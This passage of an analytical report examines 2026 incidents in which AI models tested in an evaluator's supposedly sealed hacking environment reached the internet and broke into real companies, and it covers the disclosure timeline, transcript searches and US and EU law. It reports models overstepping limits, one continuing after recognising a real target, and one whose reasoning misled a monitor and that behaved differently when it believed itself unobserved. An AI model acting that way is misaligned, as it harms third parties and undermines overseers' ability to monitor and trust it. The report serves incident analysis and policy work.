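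Suppose the evaluator learns in September that version 7.2 left the bakery's order system connected to the internet. It searches its records for that version and finds 212 runs for one customer and 90 for another. It sends each customer a list of that customer's runs and doesn't need to reveal who the other customer is. The first customer sees run 0417 on its list and reads the transcript to find out whether the model used the connection.

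The record needs separate entries for intended and measured access. If it contained only the intended setting, it would list run 0417 as having no internet access, and the customer might wrongly conclude that the run was safe. The measured entry shows that nobody tested the order system and that the last check of the bakery's name was almost four months old.

Without such records, an evaluator has to reconstruct old tests by hand. It may have deleted its logs, or changed a setting without noting which runs the change affected. The team that ran the tests may not have managed the environment. Irregular could evidently trace at least some of its runs, because it alerted OpenAI two days after Anthropic alerted Irregular. Smaller customers have less influence over an evaluator than OpenAI does, so they would gain the most from a written right.

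Keeping full transcripts for years is risky because they may contain confidential model output and working attacks, and a customer may want the evaluator to destroy them. The record of the setup is much less sensitive, so the evaluator could keep it after deleting the transcript. The customer would still learn that its run had used a faulty environment, but without a transcript or log, nobody could find out what the model had done during the run.

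### Realism and isolation

Lahav and UK AISI both defend controlled internet access in some hacking tests. If an offline test understates what a model can do, the developer may release the model with weaker protections than it needs.

When evaluators add convincing details to a simulated company, they also make it harder for a model to tell a real company from a simulated one. Anthropic made this point in defence of its models, arguing that a model could not conclude from a target's realistic appearance alone that it had left the exercise. An evaluator that builds very realistic simulations should therefore rely even less on the model to recognise a mistake.

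An evaluator can limit internet access without cutting it off entirely. It can store copies of software libraries and websites inside the sealed environment, although a model may notice that they are out of date or incomplete. It can allow access to a short list of approved sites, but even one approved site may contain the answers, as the Kimi K3 test showed. It can also send all requests through a program that filters them, but a model may attack that program. OpenAI's models broke through such a filter before reaching Hugging Face.

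Whether to give the model internet access depends on what the test is meant to measure. A model probably doesn't need it for a test of whether it can use a stolen password to move through a company's network. If the test is whether the model can research an unfamiliar product and write its own attack, some access may be worth the risk, as long as someone watches the traffic and can cut the connection.

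The companies had not chosen realism over isolation in the tests at Irregular, so this trade-off doesn't excuse what happened there. The accidental connection also made the results less useful, because the hours a model spent attacking a real company didn't show how well it could attack the simulated one.

Irregular has promised a white paper on running cyber evaluations safely. OpenAI said on 4 August that the paper would describe best practices for containment and that it looked forward to taking part. On 3 November, EconoTimes reported that Irregular was still preparing the paper and had announced no publication date. The paper does not appear to have come out by early December.

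Lahav published an 11,000-word post in August, but Bloomberg reported that it dealt with the future of AI security, not the technical details of what went wrong. The white paper would be most useful if it gave those details, including which settings failed, who was supposed to check them, and how Irregular now confirms that an environment is offline. Other evaluators could then look for the same faults in their own systems.

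## How news of the fault reached the developers and the public

Anthropic found the open connection in July 2026, after a public post by OpenAI about an attack that did not involve Irregular prompted it to start looking. Irregular learned of the fault from Anthropic, although Irregular was the only company that could see tests from all four developers.

### From a rival's post to a warning

OpenAI's post of 21 July described how its models had broken out of an internal test and attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic then checked whether Claude had ever reached the internet from a test that should have been sealed. It began reviewing old transcripts on Thursday 23 July, halted its cyber evaluations that day, and identified three incidents the next day. On Monday 27 July it notified Irregular. It also tried to contact the three affected organisations, but at first reached only two.

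Anthropic found the fault partly by luck. It looked for any model that had reached the internet during an offline test, regardless of how. If it had checked only for the software flaw that OpenAI's models had exploited to get past a barrier, it would probably have missed all three incidents, because Claude had used an open connection.

Irregular, Meta and Google could also have read OpenAI's post. None of them has said that it began a search before Anthropic's warning, and Anthropic says that Irregular did not know about the fault until then.

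Irregular passed the warning on to OpenAI on 29 July, two days after hearing from Anthropic. Griffin and Metz report in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* that Meta also learned of its incident from Irregular, but they give no date. Google heard at the end of July, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

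The public found out more slowly than the developers. Anthropic published its account on 30 July and named Irregular, so journalists could ask about the firm. OpenAI followed on 4 August. Meta confirmed its incident on 5 August, after The Information had reported it. Irregular published its own post on a Friday in August, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. The date was most likely 14 August. Google said nothing publicly until The Wall Street Journal sent it questions, according to The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms*.

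| Date in 2026 | Event | Who learned what |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI describes the Hugging Face attack | Nobody yet knows of the fault at Irregular |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts its review and halts its cyber evaluations | Anthropic suspects that Claude reached the internet |
| 24 July | Anthropic identifies three incidents | Anthropic knows of the fault |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and contacts the affected organisations | Irregular and two of the three organisations know |
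| 29 July | Irregular notifies OpenAI | OpenAI knows |
| Late July, exact days unknown | Irregular notifies Meta and Google | Meta and Google know |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its three incidents | The public learns of the fault and of one developer |
| 4 August | OpenAI publishes its incident | The public learns of a second developer |
| 5 August | Meta confirms its incident | The public learns of a third developer |
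| Probably 14 August | Irregular publishes its post | The public learns of no further developer |
| 9 September | Anthropic publishes its fourth incident | The public learns that the incidents go back to January |
| 18 September | Google confirms its incidents | The public learns of a fourth developer |

### How long each step took

| Incidents | When the runs took place | When the developer learned | When the public learned | Time from developer to public |
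|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first three | April or later | 24 July | 30 July | 6 days |
| Anthropic's fourth | January | August or early September | 9 September | At most 39 days |
| OpenAI's | Unknown | 29 July | 4 August | 6 days |
| Meta's | Early July | Late July | 5 August | 5 to 9 days |
| Google's | May | Late July | 18 September | 49 to 53 days |

The ranges for Meta and Google assume that Irregular notified them between 27 and 31 July. Google took about eight times as long as Anthropic or OpenAI to make a public statement, and its confirmation came 50 days after Anthropic's first post.

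The longest delays came before anyone knew of the problem. Irregular's warning came 8 to 13 weeks after Google's runs in May. Anthropic had the transcript of its January incident for at least six months before discovering the incident. If someone at Anthropic had read that transcript in January, and Irregular had then sealed the whole environment, the incidents at Google and Meta would almost certainly not have happened. Google's later silence did less damage because Irregular had already closed the connection.

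UK AISI detected its separate July incident three days after the evaluation began, but did not tell OpenAI until six days later, on 3 August. Irregular took much longer to discover its fault, but then warned OpenAI faster.

The third organisation affected in Anthropic's case may have been among the last to hear of the break-in. Anthropic was still trying to reach it on 30 July, so the public could read about the break-in before the company knew of it. Anthropic's post withheld the names of those affected, so the company would have found it hard to recognise itself. Anthropic had notified every affected party by 9 September, but it hasn't said when it reached this one.

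### What each party could see

Before 23 July, several organisations had evidence of the incidents but did not know what it meant. Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, whose security systems automatically removed it about an hour later. But PyPI had no obvious way to tell that the uploader was an AI model taking a test, and Anthropic contacted PyPI's team only after the July review.

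The affected organisations had whatever their own servers recorded, which could have alerted them to the attacks only if somebody had read it. If models from several developers attacked the same company, that company's logs may have contained traces of all of them. A single anonymous source familiar with the matter told Griffin and Metz that OpenAI's incident happened in the same Irregular evaluation as Anthropic's. If that is correct, it is more likely that the two developers' models attacked the same company.

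Developers could examine their own models' behaviour if they had the transcripts, but they couldn't examine their rivals' tests. A developer that found one strange run couldn't easily tell whether it had made a mistake in its own setup or the evaluator's network was open to everyone.

Irregular could have answered that question because it knew which customers had used the environment and which name it had invented for the fictional company. A list of successful connections from that environment to outside addresses, sorted by customer, would have shown the pattern. The amount of legitimate attack activity in Irregular's logs explains why its staff might overlook an attack in a transcript, but it is a weaker explanation for why nobody noticed traffic leaving a network that should have been closed.

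The companies had trouble sharing what they knew even after the discovery. Irregular now recommends that evaluators and developers agree in advance on how to share transcripts and other forensic evidence, which suggests that the companies had no such agreement in July.

### What a customer may learn about its rivals

Confidentiality limits what an evaluator can pass on. ComplexDiscovery notes that Irregular's contracts with the developers are not public, so outsiders don't know the exact limits, but OpenAI's non-disclosure terms for outside assessors give some idea of them.

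Under terms like these, an evaluator can tell a customer about that customer's own runs, but it probably can't say which rival had the same problem or what the rival's model did. Even the date of a run could be sensitive, because Irregular often tests models shortly before release. A developer that learned when Irregular tested a rival's model might guess the planned launch date.

But an evaluator can give a useful warning without this information. Irregular told OpenAI that other developers had related incidents, so OpenAI knew the fault went beyond its own test, although such a warning wouldn't let it compare the incidents in detail. OpenAI's post of 4 August doesn't name the other developers, not even Anthropic, which had published its own account five days earlier.

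The customers heard about the fault late because Irregular didn't know about it earlier. Once it knew, Irregular was able to warn them within days, so confidentiality can't explain the delay.

### Irregular's wait for its customers

Irregular wrote at the top of its August post that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers". Google had not yet commented publicly on its incidents, although Irregular had notified it about two weeks earlier. If the post came out on 14 August, Google's confirmation came 35 days later.

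Later in the same post, Irregular wrote that the timing had allowed "some of the relevant parties" to complete their disclosures. This wording fits the facts but contradicts the post's opening.

Irregular doesn't appear to have explained the discrepancy. Google may have told Irregular that it had no plans to disclose, in which case "relevant customers" could have meant only those going public. The wording could also have been careless. The post's focus on the name match can't explain why it left Google out, because one of Google's incidents also involved a name match. When Google's case came out, Irregular confirmed that it had informed the developers in late July, The Business Times reported. Irregular therefore already knew about Google's incidents when it wrote the August post, which makes the post's wording harder to defend.

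A duty of confidentiality would explain why Irregular didn't name Google. In early August, The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* reported that a spokesperson, asked directly whether the fault had affected any other customers, said the investigation was continuing and gave no details. That answer protected the customer's confidentiality without misleading anyone. The phrase "all relevant customers" was worse because readers could reasonably conclude from it that every affected developer had come forward.

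According to The Tribune, Google justified its silence by arguing that the model had done no damage and had disconnected when it discovered the mistake. Google also compared the event to a bug bounty, a programme in which a company invites outsiders to look for weaknesses in its systems and pays for what they find. The comparison is poor, because nothing in the published accounts suggests that the three companies had invited anyone to test their systems.

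Google's better defence is that it alerted the authorities and made sure the three companies knew about the fault, and that the public had already heard about it from Anthropic. But Google's silence left the public count of affected developers at three for more than six weeks. During that time, people were debating whether AI companies could regulate themselves, unaware that one of the largest had decided to keep its own incidents private.

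### Searching old transcripts

For its July search, Anthropic selected the runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. Because there were so many runs and it wanted to publish quickly, Anthropic used an "agentic search", in which an AI agent did much of the searching.

Anthropic's own search missed a set of transcripts from tests that had internet access. The company noticed them in August while collecting material for METR's outside investigation, and a scan of them revealed the fourth incident.

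The omission points to a problem with choosing which runs to check based on whether people believe the runs had internet access. The incidents happened because people were wrong about that, so a run that everyone believes was offline may be the one that most needs checking.

Anthropic's later search covered about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as its July search. It included all transcripts from the company's Frontier Red Team, which tests Claude for dangerous abilities, and many from training and from evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%, that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public network addresses. Claude reviewed these and found the four known incidents again but nothing else as serious.

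This is much stronger evidence than the July search, but a search like this can still miss incidents, because the first pass may depend on a web address appearing in the transcript. For example, a model attacking the simulated bakery Hartwell Loaves might run a script that reads a web address from a file, logs in to the real bakery's site and prints only "done". If the address never appears in the transcript, the first pass may discard the transcript, and Claude would then never review it.

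The second pass can also fail, because a model's written reasoning can mislead the Claude model that reads it. This happened when Anthropic tried a monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript. The large search found that incident, but it might have missed one with more convincing reasoning.

The four known incidents provide a rough test of the search. If it catches a share *r* of serious incidents, and its chance of catching one doesn't depend on the others, the probability that it finds all four is

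*r* × *r* × *r* × *r* = *r*⁴.

A search that catches 90% of serious incidents would find all four about 66% of the time. One that catches 80% would do so about 41% of the time, and one that catches half, about 6%. Finding all four therefore makes a very poor search unlikely, but it doesn't rule out one that misses a fifth of serious incidents. The test is weaker still because Anthropic already knew about the four incidents and may have designed the search with them in mind. Any incidents it hasn't found may be harder to detect.

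A developer's transcripts don't contain all the evidence. Another organisation may hold the record of a run, or may have deleted it. Transcripts also don't cover what happened after a run ended. For example, Anthropic's internal research model left a script for remote control on one company's systems, and only that company's records could show whether anyone used it later.

Network logs would fill some of these gaps, because they record a connection whether or not the model writes about it. Irregular says it reviewed "all relevant logs" after disabling the affected evaluation, but doesn't say how far back those logs went. The most reliable check would be to compare an evaluator's network logs with the developer's transcripts of the same runs. None of the companies has described doing this.

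Anthropic encouraged other developers to search their own records. Neither OpenAI nor Google has published the size of any search it made. Evaluators have the same reason to search their records. On 31 August, METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised a more detailed update.

### Whether a common date would have helped

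Software companies face a similar problem when one flaw affects many products. If one company announces the flaw as soon as it has a fix, attackers can use the announcement against the other companies' customers. A coordinator can tell all the companies privately, give them time to prepare, and set a date for them to publish together. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, a long-established coordinator, normally publishes 45 days after it first contacts the companies, even if some have no fix ready.

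In 2008, the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the domain name system, which translates web names into network addresses. Microsoft, Cisco and others released fixes on the same day, 8 July. Kaminsky had planned to keep the technical details secret until August, but they leaked about two weeks after the fixes came out.

In Irregular's case, a coordinator could have announced how many developers the fault had affected, even if one of them preferred to say nothing. The public would then have known that the list was incomplete. The closest example in 2026 is UK AISI's July incident. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the institute and OpenAI both published their accounts on 4 August. UK AISI named the developers of both models involved. It had told OpenAI only the day before, so publishing on the same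 date doesn't have to cause a long delay.

A long wait before disclosure would have made little sense at Irregular. Software companies keep a flaw secret because it leaves customers exposed until those customers install a repair. Irregular repaired its own environment before the first disclosure, and its customers had nothing to install. Under a 45-day wait starting on 27 July, both cases would have come out on 10 September, eight days earlier than Google's did and six weeks later than Anthropic's. Early publication also gave other evaluators a reason to check their own networks.

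The organisations that the models attacked couldn't safely wait for a common disclosure date. The models had already broken into real systems and taken credentials, whereas a software flaw may become public before anyone has used it. An affected organisation needs to know at once so that it can change its passwords and look for anything the model left behind. Each company may also have its own legal deadline for reporting a breach.

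Irregular would have been a poor coordinator. It was responsible for the network fault, and the developers pay it, so it had reasons to play down the fault and to stay silent if a customer wished. A government institute would be more independent of the developers, although it might be running its own tests with similar problems.

The four developers also had different things to disclose, because the models at Irregular did different things to different organisations. When several products contain the same flaw, by contrast, one technical description can cover most of what their users need to know. Each developer needed time to investigate, so a coordinator could have disclosed the shared fault and the number of affected developers first, and let each developer add details later.

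Coordination should be easier for an evaluator than for a software company in one respect, because an evaluator has a list of its customers, while the maker of widely copied code may not know who uses it. Irregular had notified at least OpenAI, Meta and Google within days, so by the end of July it could have given a coordinator their names and Anthropic's.

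## What the law requires after such an incident

No AI reporting law in force in 2026 clearly required Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta or Google to report what their models did at Irregular, and none put a duty on Irregular. The American state laws mostly count an incident only if it kills or injures people or causes enormous damage. The European Union's rule covers more kinds of harm, but it may not apply to tests of unreleased models.

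### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (*California Senate Bill 53*, 2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It binds "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The leading models of all four developers very probably exceed that figure. A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

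Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- Somebody gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and it must show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

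Nobody is known to have died or been injured in the incidents at Irregular, and the known harm falls far short of the threshold for catastrophic risk. The definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but the risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The known harm at Irregular consists of stolen credentials, copied data, altered systems and a deleted account.

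Deception is a stronger ground for requiring a report, at least for Claude Mythos 5. The model's written reasoning misled a monitor that Anthropic later tried on the transcript, and the model admitted possible harm more often when it thought its answer was private. The exception for tests probably wouldn't help Anthropic, because Irregular had designed its test to elicit hacking, not deception. But Anthropic's usual monitoring was off during the run, so the model had little to subvert. Anthropic also attributes the reasoning to bias, and a regulator would still have to show a higher risk of catastrophe, so the law probably did not require a report.

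A report would have revealed little about the shared cause anyway. It must give the incident's date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model, but it doesn't have to name the evaluator or the test environment. Even if all four developers had filed reports, the Office of Emergency Services might not have noticed that the incidents involved the same contractor.

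The public would have learned even less, because California exempts incident reports from its public records law and, from 2027, will publish only an annual summary with the names removed. Members of the public can also file reports, so an affected organisation could have told the state about a break-in if it knew that an AI model was responsible.

SB 53 also requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new model, and the largest developers must summarise in it how far outside evaluators were involved. Giving a model to an evaluator does not count as a release, and the summary does not have to cover accidents during testing. Developers may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but this rule doesn't apply to Irregular's claim that it had waited for "all relevant customers". Irregular is not known to have trained a frontier model, and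 the claim was about its customers' disclosures.

### New York and Illinois from 2027

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it does not require developers to report incidents in 2026. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. The report goes to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services.

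New York's shorter deadline would not have made the events at Irregular reportable, because the state's amended law closely follows California's. For example, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, shows that a model's deception is reportable only under the same conditions as in California.

An earlier version of the Act would have covered these events much better. In that version, which is on the New York State Senate's website, a "safety incident" could be a model acting autonomously without a user's request, or a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. Several models at Irregular did things nobody had requested, and an open connection in a supposedly sealed environment is a failure of a technical control. The incident also had to provide evidence of an increased risk of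 "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or very large losses, but did not have to cause such harm. A model breaking into real companies while its developer believes it is offline is at least some evidence of that risk.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repealed and replaced the earlier article in 2026, before this wording took effect. Developers now face nearly the same definition in two large states, but the repealed wording could have made them report a serious failure before it caused a disaster.

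Illinois passed a third law of this type in 2026, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). It uses California's four kinds of incident and New York's 72-hour deadline. Reports go to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. The reporting duty begins on 1 January 2027, according to a summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue can face a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report, and up to $3 million for a later violation.

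Under a 72-hour rule, a developer has to report before it understands everything that happened. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on 24 July, so its deadline would have been 27 July, the day it notified Irregular. All three states let a developer amend its first report, which makes early reporting more practical.

The deadlines also depend on what the developer knows. OpenAI's 72 hours could have started only on 29 July, when Irregular told it about the incident. If Irregular had said nothing, OpenAI might never have had a deadline, and none of the three laws would have penalised Irregular for its silence.

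A pending Senate bill would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

### The European Union's serious-incident duty

The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report relevant information about serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

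According to Agent Liability EU, a website about companies' duties under the Act, a serious incident can be a death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a violation of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The last category matters most here, because the protection of personal data is a fundamental right in the EU, and Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded users' email addresses and read their chat histories. If EU data protection law covered those users, a regulator could reasonably argue that this was a serious incident, although nobody was hurt and the financial damage may have been small. No developer has disclosed where the affected organisations or their users are.

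The main obstacle is that the models may not have been on the market. Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model's release, but not testing in real-world conditions. Irregular's tests took place in a simulation that accidentally connected to the real world, a situation the Act does not directly address. A developer would argue that everyone had planned a simulated test. A regulator could reply that real companies were attacked, regardless of the plan.

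The exclusion should not apply to a test of a model already on the market. The case for applying it is strongest for Anthropic's internal research model, which had not been released. Meta also has a case if the affected model was a pre-release version of Muse Spark 1.1, as EconoTimes reported. Whether the exclusion covers the Opus 4.7 runs depends on whether they took place before the model's release, and Anthropic has not published their exact dates.

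The European Commission has given developers little help with these questions. Its draft guidance (European Commission, 2025) covers a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, not the duty for general-purpose models. In November 2025 it published a form for reporting incidents with general-purpose models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. The form helps developers file a report but not decide whether one is required.

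The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, and the Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance with the Act. Its ninth commitment covers tracking and reporting serious incidents throughout a model's lifecycle, including before release, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This does not fit easily with the Act's exclusion of early testing. One way to reconcile them is to assume that signatories have promised more than the Act requires.

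The code also gives a signatory five days to make an initial report if its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, and 15 days for a violation of obligations that protect fundamental rights. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused. For Anthropic, five days from its discovery would have ended on 29 July. That deadline would apply only if the break-ins counted as "serious", and a developer could argue that a few stolen credentials at a small company do not. No developer appears to have said publicly whether it reported to the AI Office.

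### Whether any of these laws binds an evaluator

The three state laws apply to companies that train frontier models, and the EU duty applies to the provider of a model. Irregular fits neither description because it tests models that other companies have trained. The same is true of a non-profit such as METR.

Illinois comes closest to regulating outside reviewers. From 2028, the largest developers must hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance with the law's safety requirements. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes this as the first such requirement in any American state. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, though the developer can pay for the audit if the payment doesn't depend on the result.

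An auditor of this kind checks the developer's procedures, whereas Irregular measures what a model can do. The Illinois Act sets standards for the auditor's work and report, but its penalties apply to developers, and the auditor has no duty to report an incident in someone else's tests. An audit could still help indirectly, because the auditor must assess the developer's internal controls, including those that involve contractors, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report. An auditor who asked Anthropic how it confirmed that Irregular's environment was offline might have exposed the problem.

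California has also taken up two bills on outside checking, AB 1405 and SB 813. In their 2025 forms, AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct, and SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models or their developers. SB 813 is a poor fit for Irregular's work because measuring a model's hacking ability for a customer is not certification. AB 1405 might reach a contract tester if "audit" were defined broadly enough to include a test of ability. Even then, registration would identify testers to the state but would not require them to report a fault in their own network.

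### Why data-breach law fits badly

Data-breach laws apply to far smaller incidents than the AI laws do, and a leak of one customer database can be enough to trigger them. But they generally bind the organisation that held the data, on the assumption that the intruder is a criminal who won't report the break-in.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation that controls personal data must notify its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell those affected. Suppose a model from Irregular's environment copies the customer list of the real bakery, Hartwell Loaves. The bakery has the duty to report, but it hasn't noticed the intrusion, so its 72 hours have not started. The developer has a transcript showing what its model copied, but the breach rules do not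 require it to tell the regulator or the bakery.

This is close to what happened in July. The first two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions, and may have come under a legal duty only because Anthropic contacted them. They then had to investigate a break-in by somebody else's model and perhaps explain it to their own customers.

The GDPR also requires a company that handles data on another company's behalf to report breaches to that company. This duty does not apply here, because neither Irregular nor the developers were handling data for the organisations they affected. A developer that keeps the copied data in its transcripts may take on ordinary data protection duties for that copy, but it would have to report a breach of its own only if the copy leaked.

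American breach laws differ by state and often cover only certain combinations of data. California's law, for example, covers an email address when it comes with a password or security answer that opens an online account. Opus 4.7 downloaded email addresses in bulk, but those alone would not normally trigger such laws. The stolen credentials might, depending on whose they were.

### Liability for the intrusion

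The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. Some of its offences cover reckless damage, but the access must still be intentional. Employees at Irregular and the developers intended the models to attack simulated machines and, on their account, believed that the environment was sealed. A prosecutor would therefore struggle to show that anyone intended to enter a real company's systems.

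The UK's Computer Misuse Act creates a similar difficulty. Its basic offence requires a person to intend to gain access, though not necessarily to a particular computer, and to know that the access is unauthorised.

Opus 4.7 wrote in its reasoning that its target was a real company, and it continued. If an employee had written the same thing, it would be strong evidence against that employee and perhaps the employer. But a model is not a legal person, and courts have not settled whether what it writes can count as its developer's knowledge. A company would have a much weaker defence if its staff knew the risk and still ran more tests through the open connection after July.

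A negligence claim does not require intent. An affected organisation would have to show that the developer or evaluator owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a loss for which the law allows compensation. The evidence of carelessness is fairly strong, since a short script could have revealed at least one of the open connections. Showing such a loss is harder, because courts in both countries often refuse compensation for purely financial loss, and the cost of investigating an intrusion may fall into that category. The defendants could also point out that the site Irregular described lacked common security practices, which might reduce any compensation. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also allows some civil claims, but not for negligently designed software.

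The affected organisations had no contract with Irregular or the developers, so contract law mainly determines how Irregular and the developers divide the cost. A developer might recover its losses from Irregular, depending on their contract, but only up to what such a small firm or its insurer can pay. The state AI laws would not change this much. Illinois's Act expressly gives private parties no right to sue under it, but leaves their rights under other laws intact.

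### Claims and official inquiries

By early December, no affected organisation appears to have sued and no prosecutor to have brought charges. In August, The Record asked Irregular, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta whether any affected organisation was considering legal action and whether the police had contacted them about possible computer misuse offences. None of the four answered. Most companies would refuse to discuss a legal claim or an investigation, so their silence doesn't show that either exists.

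The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. An FTC official confirmed the inquiry to Reuters on 30 September. According to Axios, it began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July. If so, the incidents at Irregular, which became public later, can't have prompted it, although the FTC may have added them since. The agency can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so it could examine whether developers tested their models as safely as they publicly claimed. It hasn't announced any findings about Irregular.

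Senator Josh Hawley opened a separate inquiry into OpenAI in September, but it concerns the Hugging Face attack.

### The American practices of October 2026

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary advice on 16 October. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents, and it covers the incidents at Irregular far better than the reporting laws do. It calls AI "super intelligence" because of an executive order on official terminology, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.

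This advice applies directly to evaluators. According to The Vanguard USA, CISA said it was aimed particularly at unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, a description that fits the models at Irregular well. The agencies recommend giving agents clear limits, allowing network access only to a short list of approved addresses where possible, and expecting agents to find and exploit setup errors. Anthropic's tests at Irregular met none of these recommendations.

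The last three practices, which Frances Green, a lawyer who contributes to a NIST task force, summarises in the National Law Review, concern reporting. An organisation should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, even if they were not its final target. For Mythos 5, this would include PyPI and the security companies whose scanners ran the malicious package. The organisation should also give affected parties' security staff a timeline and transcripts. This would be an improvement, because an affected organisation's own logs may show that somebody entered but not why, or what they planned to do next.

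The agencies also want lessons from incidents to reach model developers, evaluators and infrastructure providers. Under this practice, Irregular would warn its other customers about the fault, as it did in late July. The practice does not specify whether the developer or the evaluator should contact an affected organisation, so the two need to agree on this before a test.

Organisations should first meet any legal duty to report to the government. They should then share details of incidents and near-misses with centres at NIST and the NSA, concentrating on what the agent did without permission and why. This second step is voluntary, so a developer can decline. Such reports would have made the shared cause at Irregular easier to find, because one body could have compared reports from all four developers.

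The agencies recommend sharing details with the public "where appropriate" and as early as feasible. That wording leaves a developer a lot of freedom. Google could say disclosure was not appropriate because its model had caused no harm, which is close to the argument it gave for staying silent until September.

The practices are voluntary, but Green expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, which would matter in a negligence case. They are weaker evidence of what was reasonable in the 2026 incidents, because the agencies published them after those tests. Companies can also make the practices binding by writing them into contracts. Participants at a NIST workshop in May, two months before anyone discovered the fault at Irregular, called for stronger contract terms on incident notification and suppliers' responsibilities, according to ExecutiveGov's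 *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

### Can a model told to hack act without instructions?

The practices apply to a "control incident", in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise its operator's explicit or implicit limits. These limits define the agent's task or preserve human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. An incident can qualify even if it affects no outside party.

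A hacking test is an awkward case because a developer could argue that its model followed instructions but broke into the wrong company. The models had been told to break into a company, and Anthropic had put no limits on where its models could search.

Whether this argument works depends on how one describes the action. Suppose an evaluator prompts a model with only the words "Get the customer list from Hartwell Loaves". If the model takes the list from the real bakery, it has followed the literal instruction. But if the prompt also gives the internal address of the simulated order system, attacking the real bakery's public website is a different action from the one the prompt described. Irregular's instructions included such internal addresses, and Irregular says the instructions did not direct any model to the real domain.

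The word "implicit" also weakens the developer's argument. Irregular and its customers planned a sealed exercise, so staying inside it was a limit even if nobody wrote it down. If only written limits counted, a developer could avoid the definition by writing a vague prompt, even though NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to state the limits clearly. The agencies also list "exploiting a weakness or misconfiguration introduced by human error" as a possible control incident in a footnote, which removes some of the remaining doubt.

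Most of Anthropic's incidents fit the definition on this reading. Nobody directed Mythos 5 to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the research model to attack neighbouring machines, or Opus 4.6 to collect credentials from a stranger's computer. The name-match cases are less clear. Opus 4.7 was pursuing a company with almost the right name, but it continued after recognising that the company was real, and it is hard to argue that it was still following its instructions at that point. If Gemini stopped as soon as it recognised its mistake, as Google says, there is a stronger argument that it misunderstood its target. But it had already guessed passwords to enter a system outside the exercise, so the definition probably covers that incident too.

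The definition is less clear about who the operator is. In these tests, the developer wrote at least some of the instructions and the evaluator chose the targets, so a model could follow the developer's prompt while exceeding the limits the evaluator intended. The agencies could have avoided some of this difficulty by defining incidents according to what the operator intended. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a NIST plan that does this, referring to "unintended actions" outside the intended scope of a task. Both companies intended the models to attack only the simulation, so the incidents would clearly qualify under that approach.

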